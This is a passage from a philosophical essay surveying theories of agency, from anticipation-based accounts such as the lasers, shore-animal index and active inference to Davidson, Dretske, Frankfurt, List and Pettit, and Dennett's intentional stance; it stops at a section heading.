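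The philosopher Mark Bickhard raises the more basic problem of what makes an internal state stand for anything at all. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S only because people who already knew the letter agreed on the code. Bickhard's *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* argues that representations can't all be codes, because a code gets its meaning from something that already has meaning. Nor does an internal state represent something just because the two regularly occur together. A scientist may notice that a pattern in a frog's nerves goes with a pattern of light, but the frog has no access to this correlation. Correlations are also too common for correlation alone to make something a representation.

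The same difficulty affects predictions. A barometer falls before a storm, so its present state correlates with later weather, but the barometer doesn't expect anything. Rosen can answer that nothing in the barometer uses the reading. This rules out the barometer, but the cell does use the early product in the breakdown of sugar, and it still isn't obvious that this product means anything to the cell.

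Bickhard, as Vernon and colleagues explain, distinguishes self-maintaining systems from recursively self-maintaining ones. A self-maintaining system helps to produce the conditions that keep it going, as a candle flame does. A recursively self-maintaining system can also switch between different ways of keeping itself going when conditions change. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, the new interaction implicitly presupposes conditions under which it will help, and that presupposition can be false. *E. coli*, for instance, will swim towards some substances that it cannot digest, because they fit the same receptors as food. Its swimming then presupposes food that isn't there. On this account, error is failed anticipation, and no designer or observer has to decide what counts as failure, because the bacterium wastes energy that it needs.

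This solves the problem of the borrowed code, but it sets a low bar for anticipation. The bacterium needs no internal state that represents later food. Its swimming only presupposes something about its situation, which must be true for the swimming to help it. One could say the same of the miswired thermostat, whose switching is useful only if the switch controls a heater. The bacterium differs because its own existence depends on the result, so the distinction rests mainly on the self-maintenance theory. To detect an error, a system needs an internal prediction as well as a presupposition, because it has to compare what happened with what it expected, as the person at the wrong switch does.

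### Anticipation without a model

Some systems anticipate events without forecasting them. The mathematician Daniel Dubois called anticipation "strong" if it comes from the system's own way of working and "weak" if it comes from a model, because a system with a model anticipates only indirectly, through the model.

Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, illustrate the difference with a baseball player who runs to catch a high ball. The player could in principle estimate the ball's speed and angle, calculate where it will land and run there, which would be weak anticipation. But the player can also watch the ball's image and run so that it rises at a constant speed. If the image is speeding up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it is slowing down, the ball will land in front. A player who keeps adjusting to prevent these changes ends up in the right place without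 having calculated where it was.

Their most striking example has no player at all. They describe two lasers, a transmitter and a receiver. Some of the transmitter's light returns to it after a delay τ, whereas the receiver gets the transmitter's light almost at once. If x is the state of the transmitter, y is the state of the receiver, and a and b are constants, the equations are:

dx/dt = −a x(t) − b sin x(t − τ)

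dy/dt = −a y(t) − b sin x(t)

To see what the receiver does, write the first equation for a moment τ later. The state x(t + τ) then changes at the rate −a x(t + τ) − b sin x(t). The last term is the same as in the receiver's equation, so it disappears when we subtract one equation from the other:

d/dt [y(t) − x(t + τ)] = −a [y(t) − x(t + τ)]

The difference between the receiver's current state and the transmitter's state a time τ later therefore shrinks towards zero. After a while, the receiver does what the transmitter will do next, even though the transmitter's light varies chaotically. Experimenters have observed this with real lasers.

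The transmitter's next state depends on light that is already on its way back to it. The receiver gets the same light sooner, so it can reach that state first without predicting anything. In the same way, a household with a faster television signal cheers a goal before the neighbours do.

Stepp and Turvey define anticipating as staying ahead of something else in phase, so by their definition the receiver anticipates. This definition suits their purpose, which is to show that coupling might explain biological rhythms, conditioned reflexes and skilled movement without internal models. But it would make anticipation a poor test of agency, because nobody thinks the receiver is doing anything in the sense that the diver is.

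Requiring a model is awkward too, because it seems to exclude the baseball player, whose running is clearly an action. But the player runs to catch the ball, and presumably expects to have a chance of catching it. Someone can expect this while steering by a method that involves no prediction.

### Four conditions and a proposed index

López-Díaz and Gershenson have tried to say exactly what anticipation adds to self-maintenance. They complain that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, so stability can't be what makes something an agent. They separate four conditions that other theories tend to run together:

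| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It produces and maintains the constraints that it needs to continue, while taking in matter and energy from outside. |
| Goal-directedness | Its organisation steers it towards states in which it can continue to exist. |
| Agency | It produces an anticipatory structure of its own, which changes its coupling with its surroundings before the relevant future state has fully arrived. |
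| Open-endedness | It can change what it is able to sense and do, and what counts as success for it. |

For the kind of biological agency that López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory mainly concerns, a system needs anticipation as well as autonomy and goals. In their view, a cell that only repaired the effects of disturbances after they happened would have goals but would not be an agent. This is stricter than the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which only requires a self-maintaining system to adaptively modulate its coupling with its environment. The conditions do not have to evolve in order, and machines, viruses and groups of organisms may partly meet some of them and not others.

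In this theory, anticipation comes from the different speeds at which a cell's parts work. An enzyme acts much faster than the cell can replace it, so what the cell makes at one time limits what it can do later. López-Díaz and Gershenson represent these dependences as a network of probabilities that runs across time, then delete parts of it to see what is left. Without sensing and response, the system can still maintain itself, but it can no longer adjust how it deals with its surroundings, so it isn't an agent. They say that anticipation in such a network is the way the cell's present organisation, including the traces of its past, affects which futures are likely, rather than clairvoyance or "a separately installed predictor".

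This argument may prove too little. A riverbed also carries traces of earlier floods that affect where the next one goes, and a riverbed doesn't anticipate floods. The cell differs because it maintains its own traces, but this shows that the traces belong to the cell, not that they concern the future. A test is needed to show that, and they propose one, which they call the Anticipatory Modulation Index:

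AMI = L(A<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>, V<sub>t</sub>) − L(A<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>, V<sub>t</sub>, I<sub>t</sub>)

A<sub>t</sub> is the system's action at time t. S<sub>t</sub> is the state of its sensors, E<sub>t</sub> the state of its environment, H<sub>t</sub> its relevant history, and V<sub>t</sub> its viability, or how well placed it is to stay in existence. I<sub>t</sub> stands for internal variables that may carry information about future conditions affecting its viability. L is a loss, which measures how badly an investigator predicts the action from the variables listed after the bar. The index is how much adding I<sub>t</sub> to the other variables improves the prediction.

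In an invented example, a small shore animal buries itself before the falling tide leaves the sand dry, and biologists suspect that a hormone with a tidal rhythm prompts it to dig. When they predict digging from the animal's senses, surroundings, history and condition, they are wrong 40% of the time. When they also measure the hormone, they are wrong 15% of the time. With the share of wrong predictions as the loss, the index is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25.

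This doesn't yet show that the hormone is part of an anticipatory structure. The muscles might release it as they get ready to dig, in which case it would help to predict the digging without influencing it. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also demand an intervention, and report the result as a pair of numbers:

AMS = (G<sub>pred</sub>, G<sub>int</sub>)

G<sub>pred</sub> measures how much better the investigator can predict the system's future viability, rather than its present action as in the first index, after adding I<sub>t</sub> to the present environmental and reactive variables. G<sub>int</sub> measures how much behaviour that protects future viability declines when the experimenter disrupts I<sub>t</sub>. The experiment needs controls for lost energy and general damage, since a sick animal may stop digging for reasons unrelated to anticipation.

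Suppose that measuring the hormone reduces wrong predictions about which animals will dry out from 30% to 18%, so G<sub>pred</sub> is 0.12. The biologists then block the hormone in some animals and give others an equally stressful injection that doesn't affect it. The animals with the blocked hormone bury themselves in time on 55% of tides and the others on 90%, so G<sub>int</sub> is 0.35. The table compares this result with two other invented ones.

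| What the biologists measured and disrupted | G<sub>pred</sub> | G<sub>int</sub> | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone that prompts digging before the sand dries | 0.12 | 0.35 | Anticipation |
| By-product of muscles getting ready to dig | 0.12 | 0 | A correlation with no influence on digging |
| Nerve that carries a signal of present dryness | 0 | 0.35 | Ordinary feedback |

A good score on both numbers does not prove anticipation. A nerve that triggers the digging muscles might also score well, because its activity shows that the animal is about to save itself and cutting it stops the digging. To account for this, the investigators would have to include the action among the variables they start with. The anticipation they find may also belong to a part of the animal rather than to the whole animal. Collier, in *Conditions for Fully Autonomous Anticipation*, notes that parts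 of a complex system can anticipate and adapt on their own, sometimes against the interests of the whole.

A robot with a tide table in its memory could also score well on both measures. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore require two further measures for agency. The first is the share of the structures connecting signals to responses that the system produces or maintains itself, with each structure weighted by how much it matters to the system's viability. The robot would score close to zero on this, since a factory made its parts. The second is how much an investigator can learn about the system's later actions from its sensing, and about its later sensing from its actions. By the same standard, they hold that a trained language model is not autonomous on its own, though they allow that it could be a component of a larger system that is.

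López-Díaz and Gershenson call all of these measures preliminary and set no score above which something counts as an agent. They ask investigators to report how much their results depend on the variables and time scale they chose. They also say the measures would be too permissive if, for example, self-reproducing chemical vesicles scored as strong agents.

### Active inference

Active inference, an approach developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also connects agency with prediction. It describes a system as having a model that assigns probabilities to observations. The less probable an observation o is, the greater its surprise, defined as −ln p(o). Surprise is often too hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. A system can reduce its free energy by revising its estimate of what is going on or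 by acting to change what it observes. Someone who steps into a cold shower can conclude that the boiler is off or turn the tap to warm the water.

This much applies to systems that merely resist disturbances. When something pushes such a system away from its usual states, it tends to return, and an observer can describe the return as a reduction in free energy. A more demanding version concerns systems that select actions by their expected consequences. For each possible course of action π, the system estimates an expected free energy:

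G(π) = risk + ambiguity

The risk is the difference between the observations the system expects if it does π and the ones it prefers. The ambiguity is how poorly those observations would reveal the state of the world. The system favours courses of action with low G. For example, someone looking for their keys in a dark room has a reason to turn on the light first, because it makes everything they see afterwards more informative. To compare values of G, a system must predict the results of actions it may never take. This is planning, whereas a system can return to its usual state without predicting anything.

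López-Díaz and Gershenson object that the general formalism applies to far too many systems. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all have steady states that can be described with probabilities, as organisms do. The formalism also separates the inside of a system from the outside with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. Where this boundary lies depends on which variables the modeller chooses, and the boundary doesn't explain why a cell keeps repairing its membrane. López-Díaz and Gershenson are willing to use the mathematics only to describe a system after other evidence has shown that it maintains itself.

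Defenders of active inference can reply that agents are the systems that plan, and a pendulum doesn't plan. This answers the objection, but then selecting actions by their expected consequences distinguishes agents, and reducing free energy no longer does. People described that kind of selection long before anyone used free energy to do so. Fitting the equation to an animal's behaviour also shows only that the animal behaves as if it had compared values of G, not that it actually compared them.

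### How much modelling is enough?

Two accounts by philosophers and physicists differ widely in the modelling they require of an agent. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way geared towards later interaction. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling, provided the sorting informs what the system does next. They accept that even a single electron could in principle be an agent if it could categorise its surroundings using its position and spin, a quantum property of particles.

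Agents become more complex as their models do. Some have feedback loops between their models. Others store past patterns and take them into account when a new input arrives. The most complex agents build scenarios that have never happened and use them to prepare, and only these agents clearly plan. In the simplest agents, a category formed now affects a later interaction, but the agent doesn't need to represent that interaction in advance, so a coin-sorting machine would seem to qualify as an agent.

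Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask for much more. Their agent must be able to build a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. They express the value of an action with the usual formula for expected utility:

E<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup> U<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup>

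E<sub>i</sub> is the expected utility of action i, p<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup> is the probability that it leads to outcome j, and U<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup> is how desirable that outcome is. In Adlam and colleagues' example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus, and there is an 80% chance of rain. The exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3. Adlam and colleagues require only the ability to do roughly what this arithmetic describes. They don't assume that people actually do the arithmetic or always choose well.

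Adlam and colleagues are interested in how agents compare actions because it involves copying. To compare walking with taking the bus, a person has to use the same mental picture of the morning twice, once to predict how each option would go. Quantum mechanics forbids any process that perfectly copies an arbitrary unknown state, so a system that worked by quantum mechanics alone, without the stable features of the everyday world, could not make such copies in general. They conclude that no such system could be an agent in their sense.

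Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent in a complex environment couldn't rely on a stored list of what to do in each situation. They say the list would be impossibly long, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals, and that it would be little help in a situation it didn't cover. This is a good argument that flexible agents need models, but it applies much less to a creature that faces a few situations again and again, for which a short list might be enough. Adlam and colleagues also cite experiments in which people feel more in control when their options lead to different outcomes. But these experiments are about how it feels to be an agent, and a creature might act without having that feeling.

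### Too strict or too weak

The range from electrons to commuters makes it hard to say how much anticipation an agent needs, which is the most serious objection to requiring it. If agents must plan, bacteria and probably many animals are not agents, although a bacterium that swims towards food looks like a good example of a simple agent. If the requirement is weak enough to include every organism, it also seems to include things that don't act, such as the receiving laser or a coin-sorting machine.

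One reply is that simple organisms anticipate more than they seem to. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that regulation inside a cell runs ahead of the environment, because signals within the cell take milliseconds to seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, while the conditions the cell faces often change over minutes, hours or longer. They add that an action, once started, runs through a fixed series of steps, so that each step already brings with it the next one and the sensations that go with it. But speed alone does not show anticipation, since a thermostat's switch also works much faster than the room cools, and the thermostat only reacts promptly. By Rosen's definition, something in the cell would also have to correspond to a later state of the environment. Soto-Astorga and Letelier think that a long history of interaction produces this correspondence, and experiments on particular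 microbes can test whether it has.

Others reply that anticipation comes in degrees. Christensen and Hooker describe it as developing from something vague into explicit models, and Barzegar and colleagues rank agents by how complex their modelling is. A concept like "tall" is useful without a sharp boundary because some people are clearly not tall, but clear cases of non-agents are hard to find on a scale that starts with an electron. Barzegar and colleagues answer that their definition excludes physical systems that have no internal structure for sorting information or make no use of it. Their definition still counts very simple machines as agents.

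One could also accept that simple organisms are not agents. Adlam and colleagues come close to this view when they set aside thermostats and cells to study the kind of agency people show when they deliberate, though they don't claim that theirs is the only legitimate concept. This view is consistent, but it makes the disagreement partly about words. A bacterium still differs from a falling rock in ways that matter, and someone who won't call it an agent needs another term for it.

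López-Díaz and Gershenson take a position in between. They require an internal structure that carries information about the future, affects behaviour and comes from the system itself. The barometer, the receiving laser and the coin-sorting machine all fail this requirement, but no organism can be ruled out without an experiment. An organism that did fail would be hard to classify. A cell might, for example, find its food by feedback alone but build and repair itself as other cells do. It would have its own goals and usually reach them, and its swimming might look just like that of a cell with an internal prediction. The argument from the miswired thermostat gives a reason to think that such a cell could not tell when its action had failed, but it doesn't show that the cell was not acting.

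## Agents as beings that act for reasons

Philosophers who study human action usually start with reasons. A hunger striker, for example, might want a law changed and believe that refusing food will help. Someone who eats just as little because they have no appetite isn't on hunger strike. On this approach, an agent is a being whose wants and beliefs lead it to do what it does.

### The standard theory

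The best-known version of this idea is in the American philosopher Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers, the earliest from 1963. Davidson holds that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or an urge. Davidson writes that a man may long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

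Davidson also argues that the reason must cause the action. Suppose someone wants to annoy their neighbour and knows that mowing the lawn at eight will do it, but mows at eight only because rain is forecast for nine. They had two reasons to mow but acted only on the one about the rain. Davidson explains this by saying that only that reason caused the mowing.

People also do many things they don't intend. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson treats flipping the switch and alerting the prowler as a single event with several descriptions, and counts it as an action because the man did it intentionally under at least one of them. If someone empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, spilling the coffee is also their action, because they meant to empty the cup. If somebody else jogs their arm, they still spill the coffee,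 but the spill isn't their action because they don't do anything intentionally.

Davidson first thought that having an intention was just acting on an attitude and a belief of this sort. He later changed his mind, because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. Many philosophers now treat intentions as states in their own right. The standard theory therefore has two versions, one in which an action is an event caused in the right way by a belief and a desire, and one in which the cause is an intention.

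Both versions normally involve the future. While the room is still dark, the man at the switch wants it to be light and believes that flipping the switch will make it light. His belief is an internal prediction of what his movement will do, and the miswired thermostat had nothing that made such a prediction. This kind of prediction needn't involve planning. Davidson describes a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. The cook need not have gone through any reasoning, let alone compared sage with thyme.

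Some actions involve the future less. Someone who hums because they enjoy it may want only to keep humming, and believe only that they are humming. Davidson's definition covers this case, because the belief need only be about what kind of action it is. So on the standard theory, agents normally anticipate what comes next, but they don't need a forecast for every action.

### The climber who loses his grip

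The words "in the right way" are very hard to explain. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that he could get rid of both by loosening his hold, and this thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally, and he doesn't seem to have done anything at all.

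Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. It is also a problem for accounts of agency based on anticipation. The climber's thought of being rid of the weight is an internal prediction. López-Díaz and Gershenson's test would require an experimenter to remove that prediction, and without it the climber would have kept hold of the rope. So an internal prediction can bring about what it predicts without anyone having acted.

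Some deviant chains run outside the body. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Philosophers usually deal with such cases by requiring the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. This requirement doesn't help with the climber, who might have had no plan beyond loosening his hold.

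The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* list several proposals for cases like the climber's. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop require the movement to be sensitive to the mental state behind it. If the climber had wanted to let the rope out slowly, a hand under his control would have done so, but his nerves would still have made him drop it. Myles Brand and Alfred Mele require the mental state to cause the movement directly, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between.

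Brand and Mele's proposal must also explain why the signals in the nerves and muscles that always come between an intention and a movement are harmless, while nervousness isn't. Sensitivity seems more promising, but it may not be enough. Suppose the climber's hand is paralysed, and a surgeon who can read his brain chooses to move it exactly as the climber wishes. The hand then responds perfectly to the climber's wishes, but the surgeon seems to be the one moving it.

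Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. He came to think that the theory gives only necessary conditions, since something can have such causes without being an action. The theory still excludes the falling rock, which has no beliefs or desires, but it doesn't explain the control that the climber has when he lets out rope on purpose and lacks when nervousness loosens his grip.

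### Dretske on machines, plants and animals

The philosopher Fred Dretske focused on whether the content of a thought makes any difference to what the thinker does. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with it. A belief might likewise cause a movement through its electrical properties alone, regardless of what the belief is about. Dretske's condition for agency is that "The thinking must explain the doing," a line from a 1999 paper quoted in *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer, 2007).

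To explain how this could happen, Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause, which *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates with a thermostat. The triggering cause is the fall in temperature that makes the thermostat turn on the heater. The structuring cause is the wiring, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The electrician who wired it chose a part because it responds to temperature, so what the part indicates helps explain the wiring, but only through the electrician's thinking.

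Dretske's plant changes colour at a time that suits its pollinators. Botanists say that it does this "in order to" attract them, but Dretske objects that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Natural selection, rather than an electrician, set up this response. The anticipation is built in, and for Dretske it doesn't make the plant an agent.

An animal that learns is different because its own experience can change what its internal states make it do. Suppose a bird eats a bitter butterfly, is sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. Something in the bird's brain that responds to the wing pattern now makes it turn away, because the bird has experienced that pattern together with a bitter taste and sickness. Dretske thinks that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over movement because of what it indicates. A desire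 for some result is, roughly, a tendency for internal states to gain control over a movement when that movement brings the result.

This makes learning, rather than forecasting, the mark of an agent. The bird doesn't need to picture itself being sick again, because its earlier sickness has already changed how it responds. A single cell could be a candidate for agency if it learned from its own experience, but if all its responses were inherited, it would be in the same position as the plant.

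Ludwig has several objections to Dretske's account. If a fully formed adult had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still say that they opened the window because they wanted fresh air, even though they had never learned anything. Beliefs also aren't tied to particular movements. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting against you, depending on what else they believe and want. Ludwig's deeper objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its content by coming to control a movement, so the content comes too late to explain how the state got that control.

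The timing objection seems the most damaging, since Dretske wanted to show that the content of thoughts explains behaviour. It does less harm to his contrast between the bird and the plant, because the bird's own experience set up its response, whatever one says about the content of its beliefs, and nothing similar happened to the plant.

### Plans and fuller agency

Michael Bratman writes about actions that take months or years. Someone who decides in March to run a marathon in October will get up early to train and turn down a holiday in September, usually without reconsidering the decision every morning. Bratman argues that intentions, unlike desires and beliefs alone, settle a question in advance so that the person can plan other things around the answer.

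The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes how Bratman later developed this into an account of what he calls "full-blown agency". People have policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. A former gambler, for example, may still feel the urge to bet but have a policy of giving it no weight. Bratman thinks the policy represents where the former gambler stands better than the urge does, partly because such policies help to unify a person's life over time.

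This is a very demanding form of anticipation, but Bratman doesn't make it a condition of being an agent. A dog can run for a ball because it wants the ball, without having any policy about its desires. Mele makes the related point that people who act half-heartedly or against their better judgement still take part in what they do, although in a defective way. Adlam and colleagues' requirement that an agent be able to compare alternatives fits Bratman's richer kind of agency much better than it fits agency in general.

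### Spiders, cells and dogs

Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, which makes even dogs a problem for his view. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) complains that modern philosophers of action focus almost entirely on humans, and that those who do include dogs and cats mostly stretch the human account to fit them. If the standard theory is meant to cover every agent, this is a serious objection, because many animals seem to act without anything like human reasons.

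Harry Frankfurt used a spider to make this point in 1978. He compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same way because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling the strings. Only the first spider is doing the moving. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* sets out the reasoning as follows:

1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between actions and things that merely happen.
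2. The contrast in human lives is the same.
3. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate.
4. So intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intentions cannot explain it in human beings either.

One could reject step 3. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* considers this objection using the example of *Portia*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. But it also quotes the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts and that many animals control their behaviour flexibly without them. The last step looks weaker. Fish and people both breathe, so a general account of breathing can't mention lungs, but lungs still explain how people breathe. Similarly, if spiders don't have intentions, Frankfurt's argument shows that a general account of action can't mention them, but not that human beings act without them.

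Frankfurt's own general account relies on guidance. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing to change them, but the driver is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. The pupil of an eye also adjusts usefully to the light, but a mechanism in the eye guides it, not the person. This account fits the climber, since the rope slips without his guidance. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) takes deviant chains as a reason to give up causal theories and explain action by control instead. Defenders of the standard theory reply that an intention can go on guiding a movement after starting it, so a causal theory can include guidance too.

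A creature can guide its movements without a forecast, by correcting its course whenever it starts to go wrong. It is harder to say whether single cells guide their movements. A bacterium corrects its course, but one could compare the machinery that does this to the mechanism in the eye. Frankfurt's examples don't show how to tell guidance by a cell from guidance by a mechanism inside it.

Tyler Burge gives a more definite answer. He defines primitive agency as coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour. It requires no representation, and therefore no internal prediction. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, is an agent when it swims but not when it digests. Burge also thinks that perceiving requires a creature to represent time. Gross disputes this in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, but the dispute doesn't concern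 Burge's simplest agents, because they don't perceive.

Burge's account doesn't make clear what "central" means. Pollon considers whether it could refer to a cell's nucleus or a central nervous system, and concludes that the account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. That may be too harsh, since the account does distinguish a spider that walks from one moved by strings. But requiring a nervous system would exclude the paramecium, and without some such requirement it is unclear why the paramecium's swimming comes from the whole cell and its digestion doesn't. Pollon prefers a test biologists can carry out: whether an organism moves towards the best overall place for it when different features of its surroundings matter to it at once. He argues that some simple organisms do this, and his account neither requires nor rules out representations.

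In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that an agent settles what happens. Whether a dog will get up from the rug at a particular moment is open until the dog settles it by getting up. Steward's agents need a body they can move, some kind of point of view, and simple states such as wanting and perceiving. They don't need to use language or forecast anything. A single cell would qualify only if it had a point of view, which most people doubt.

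Steward objects that the standard theory turns action into a chain of events in which nobody does anything. Mele answers this sort of complaint by saying that the agent is simply the human being who has the desires and intentions, and one could say the same of a dog. On Steward's own view, if earlier events had already fixed everything the dog would do, the dog would have nothing left to settle and would never act. She accepts this surprising consequence. But the difference between Frankfurt's two spiders seems clear even to people with no opinion on whether the laws of physics leave the future open.

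### One central kind of agency

Defenders of the standard theory can also answer the charge by limiting the theory to intentional agency. This reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, treats intentional agency as one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. The theory is then compatible with Barandiaran and colleagues' view that bacteria are minimal agents, and with counting Frankfurt's spider as an agent.

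Skilled human action poses another challenge to the theory. A saxophonist improvising a solo responds to the other players too quickly to think about each note, and some philosophers argue that such skills need no mental representations. Defenders reply that the theory doesn't require conscious thought, and that trained routines usually serve an intention, such as the intention to play the solo. This seems right about the solo as a whole, though it is less clear that the player has a belief and a desire for each note. Davidson's rule, however, requires only that the playing be intentional under some description.

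The reply that intentional agency is the central kind, though not the only one, does defend the standard theory, but the theory then no longer explains what separates agents from things that merely have effects. We still need an account of what the hunger striker and the spider have in common. Which kind of agency is central also depends on one's interests. Intentional agency is central to praise, blame and the law, while a biologist studying how behaviour evolved might reasonably start with the spider.

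### A robot with beliefs and desires

Christian List and Philip Pettit keep beliefs and desires but ask much less of them. They wanted to know whether a group such as a committee could be an agent, so they needed conditions that didn't depend on having a brain. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes the three that they arrived at in 2011:

- The system has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment.
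- It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
- It can process these states so that it intervenes suitably when its environment doesn't match what it requires.

Their example is a small robot on wheels that moves among some cylinders and inspects them. It leaves standing cylinders alone, but when one falls over, it goes to the cylinder and sets it upright. One of the robot's states registers that the cylinder has fallen, another specifies upright cylinders as the goal, and together they produce the robot's movement. A cylinder with a weight in its base would also end up upright after falling, but nothing in it represents that it has fallen.

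These conditions don't require anticipation. The robot works by feedback and doesn't need to predict that a cylinder is about to fall. A bacterium could qualify if its receptors count as depicting its surroundings and something else in it counts as specifying what it requires. But a thermostat nearly qualifies too. The bend of its metal strip varies with the room's temperature, its dial specifies the required temperature, and it turns on the heating when the two don't match.

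List and Pettit treat responsibility as separate from agency, so the robot can be an agent even though people may resist calling it one because they wouldn't blame it for anything. To be responsible, an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. The robot fails at least the second condition, but so does a spider, and a spider's walking is still something it does.

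A better reason for doubt is that the robot's states may not be beliefs and desires. Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett would attribute beliefs and desires to the robot simply because doing so clearly helps to predict what it does. Most defenders of the standard theory also require a belief to be a real internal state with the right content. They disagree about what gives a state its content. Dretske would require the robot to have learned for itself what a fallen cylinder looks like.

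## Agents as whatever is best described as pursuing goals

Some philosophers and engineers think a system is an agent if the best way to describe or predict its behaviour is to treat it as pursuing goals. On this view, it needn't maintain itself, make forecasts or have any particular kind of internal state. For example, you could predict the next move of List and Pettit's robot by studying its circuits, but it would be much easier to assume that the robot wants the cylinders to stand upright and can tell when one has fallen.

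### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people rely on the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its designer intended, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it should believe and want in its position, and expect it to act in the way that would best achieve what it wants. A decent player can predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone could predict its move by tracing the currents in its chips.

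Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that anything counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. The word "usefully" excludes many things, such as a thrown stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's physics gives us directly. The definition also excludes the compass needle, which Rosenblueth and Wiener ended up calling purposeful, because physics predicts where the needle will point and it doesn't help to add that the needle wants to point north.

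The thermostat is a borderline case because "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally short and equally good at predicting what it does. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude it by allowing talk of goals only when a goal unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A dog that wants to go out may scratch at the door, bark or fetch its lead, and only the goal connects these actions. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because the same switch closes for the same reason every time it turns on the heating.

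The intentional stance only requires a system to behave as a rational agent would. The person taking the stance predicts that behavior, so the system doesn't have to anticipate anything.

### Are the patterns real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that agency is more than a convenient fiction, even if agents are whatever people find it useful to treat as agents, because the intentional stance picks out patterns that are really there.

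Dennett's simplest example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Along each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars, but the printer has also added some stray dots. Sending the frame to someone by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Stating the rule and listing the exceptions is usually shorter. Ten bits can identify any dot, so nine stray dots take about 90 bits, plus a few more for the rule. If the dots are completely random, no rule makes the message shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

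Dennett applies this test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off in steps. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer, which could then play chess. Predicting the chess computer's behaviour perfectly from the rule would mean working out the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the arrangement as a chess player could predict its next move in their head, with a small risk of error. For Dennett, the pattern is real because recognising it makes prediction so much easier, even though the rule contains nothing about chess.

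In Dennett's example, two people, Brown and Jones, describe a third person's beliefs and desires differently but predict her behaviour equally well over many years, although each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Dennett accepts that there might then be no further fact about which description gives her real beliefs. Both descriptions would pick out real patterns in her behaviour, and an observer would choose whichever was more practical.

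A real pattern of goal-seeking may also not show which thing has the goal. A toy boat on a pond may steer around the ducks and head for the far bank. We can predict its course by assuming it wants to get there, but if a child is steering it by radio, the child is the agent.

### When biologists talk about agents

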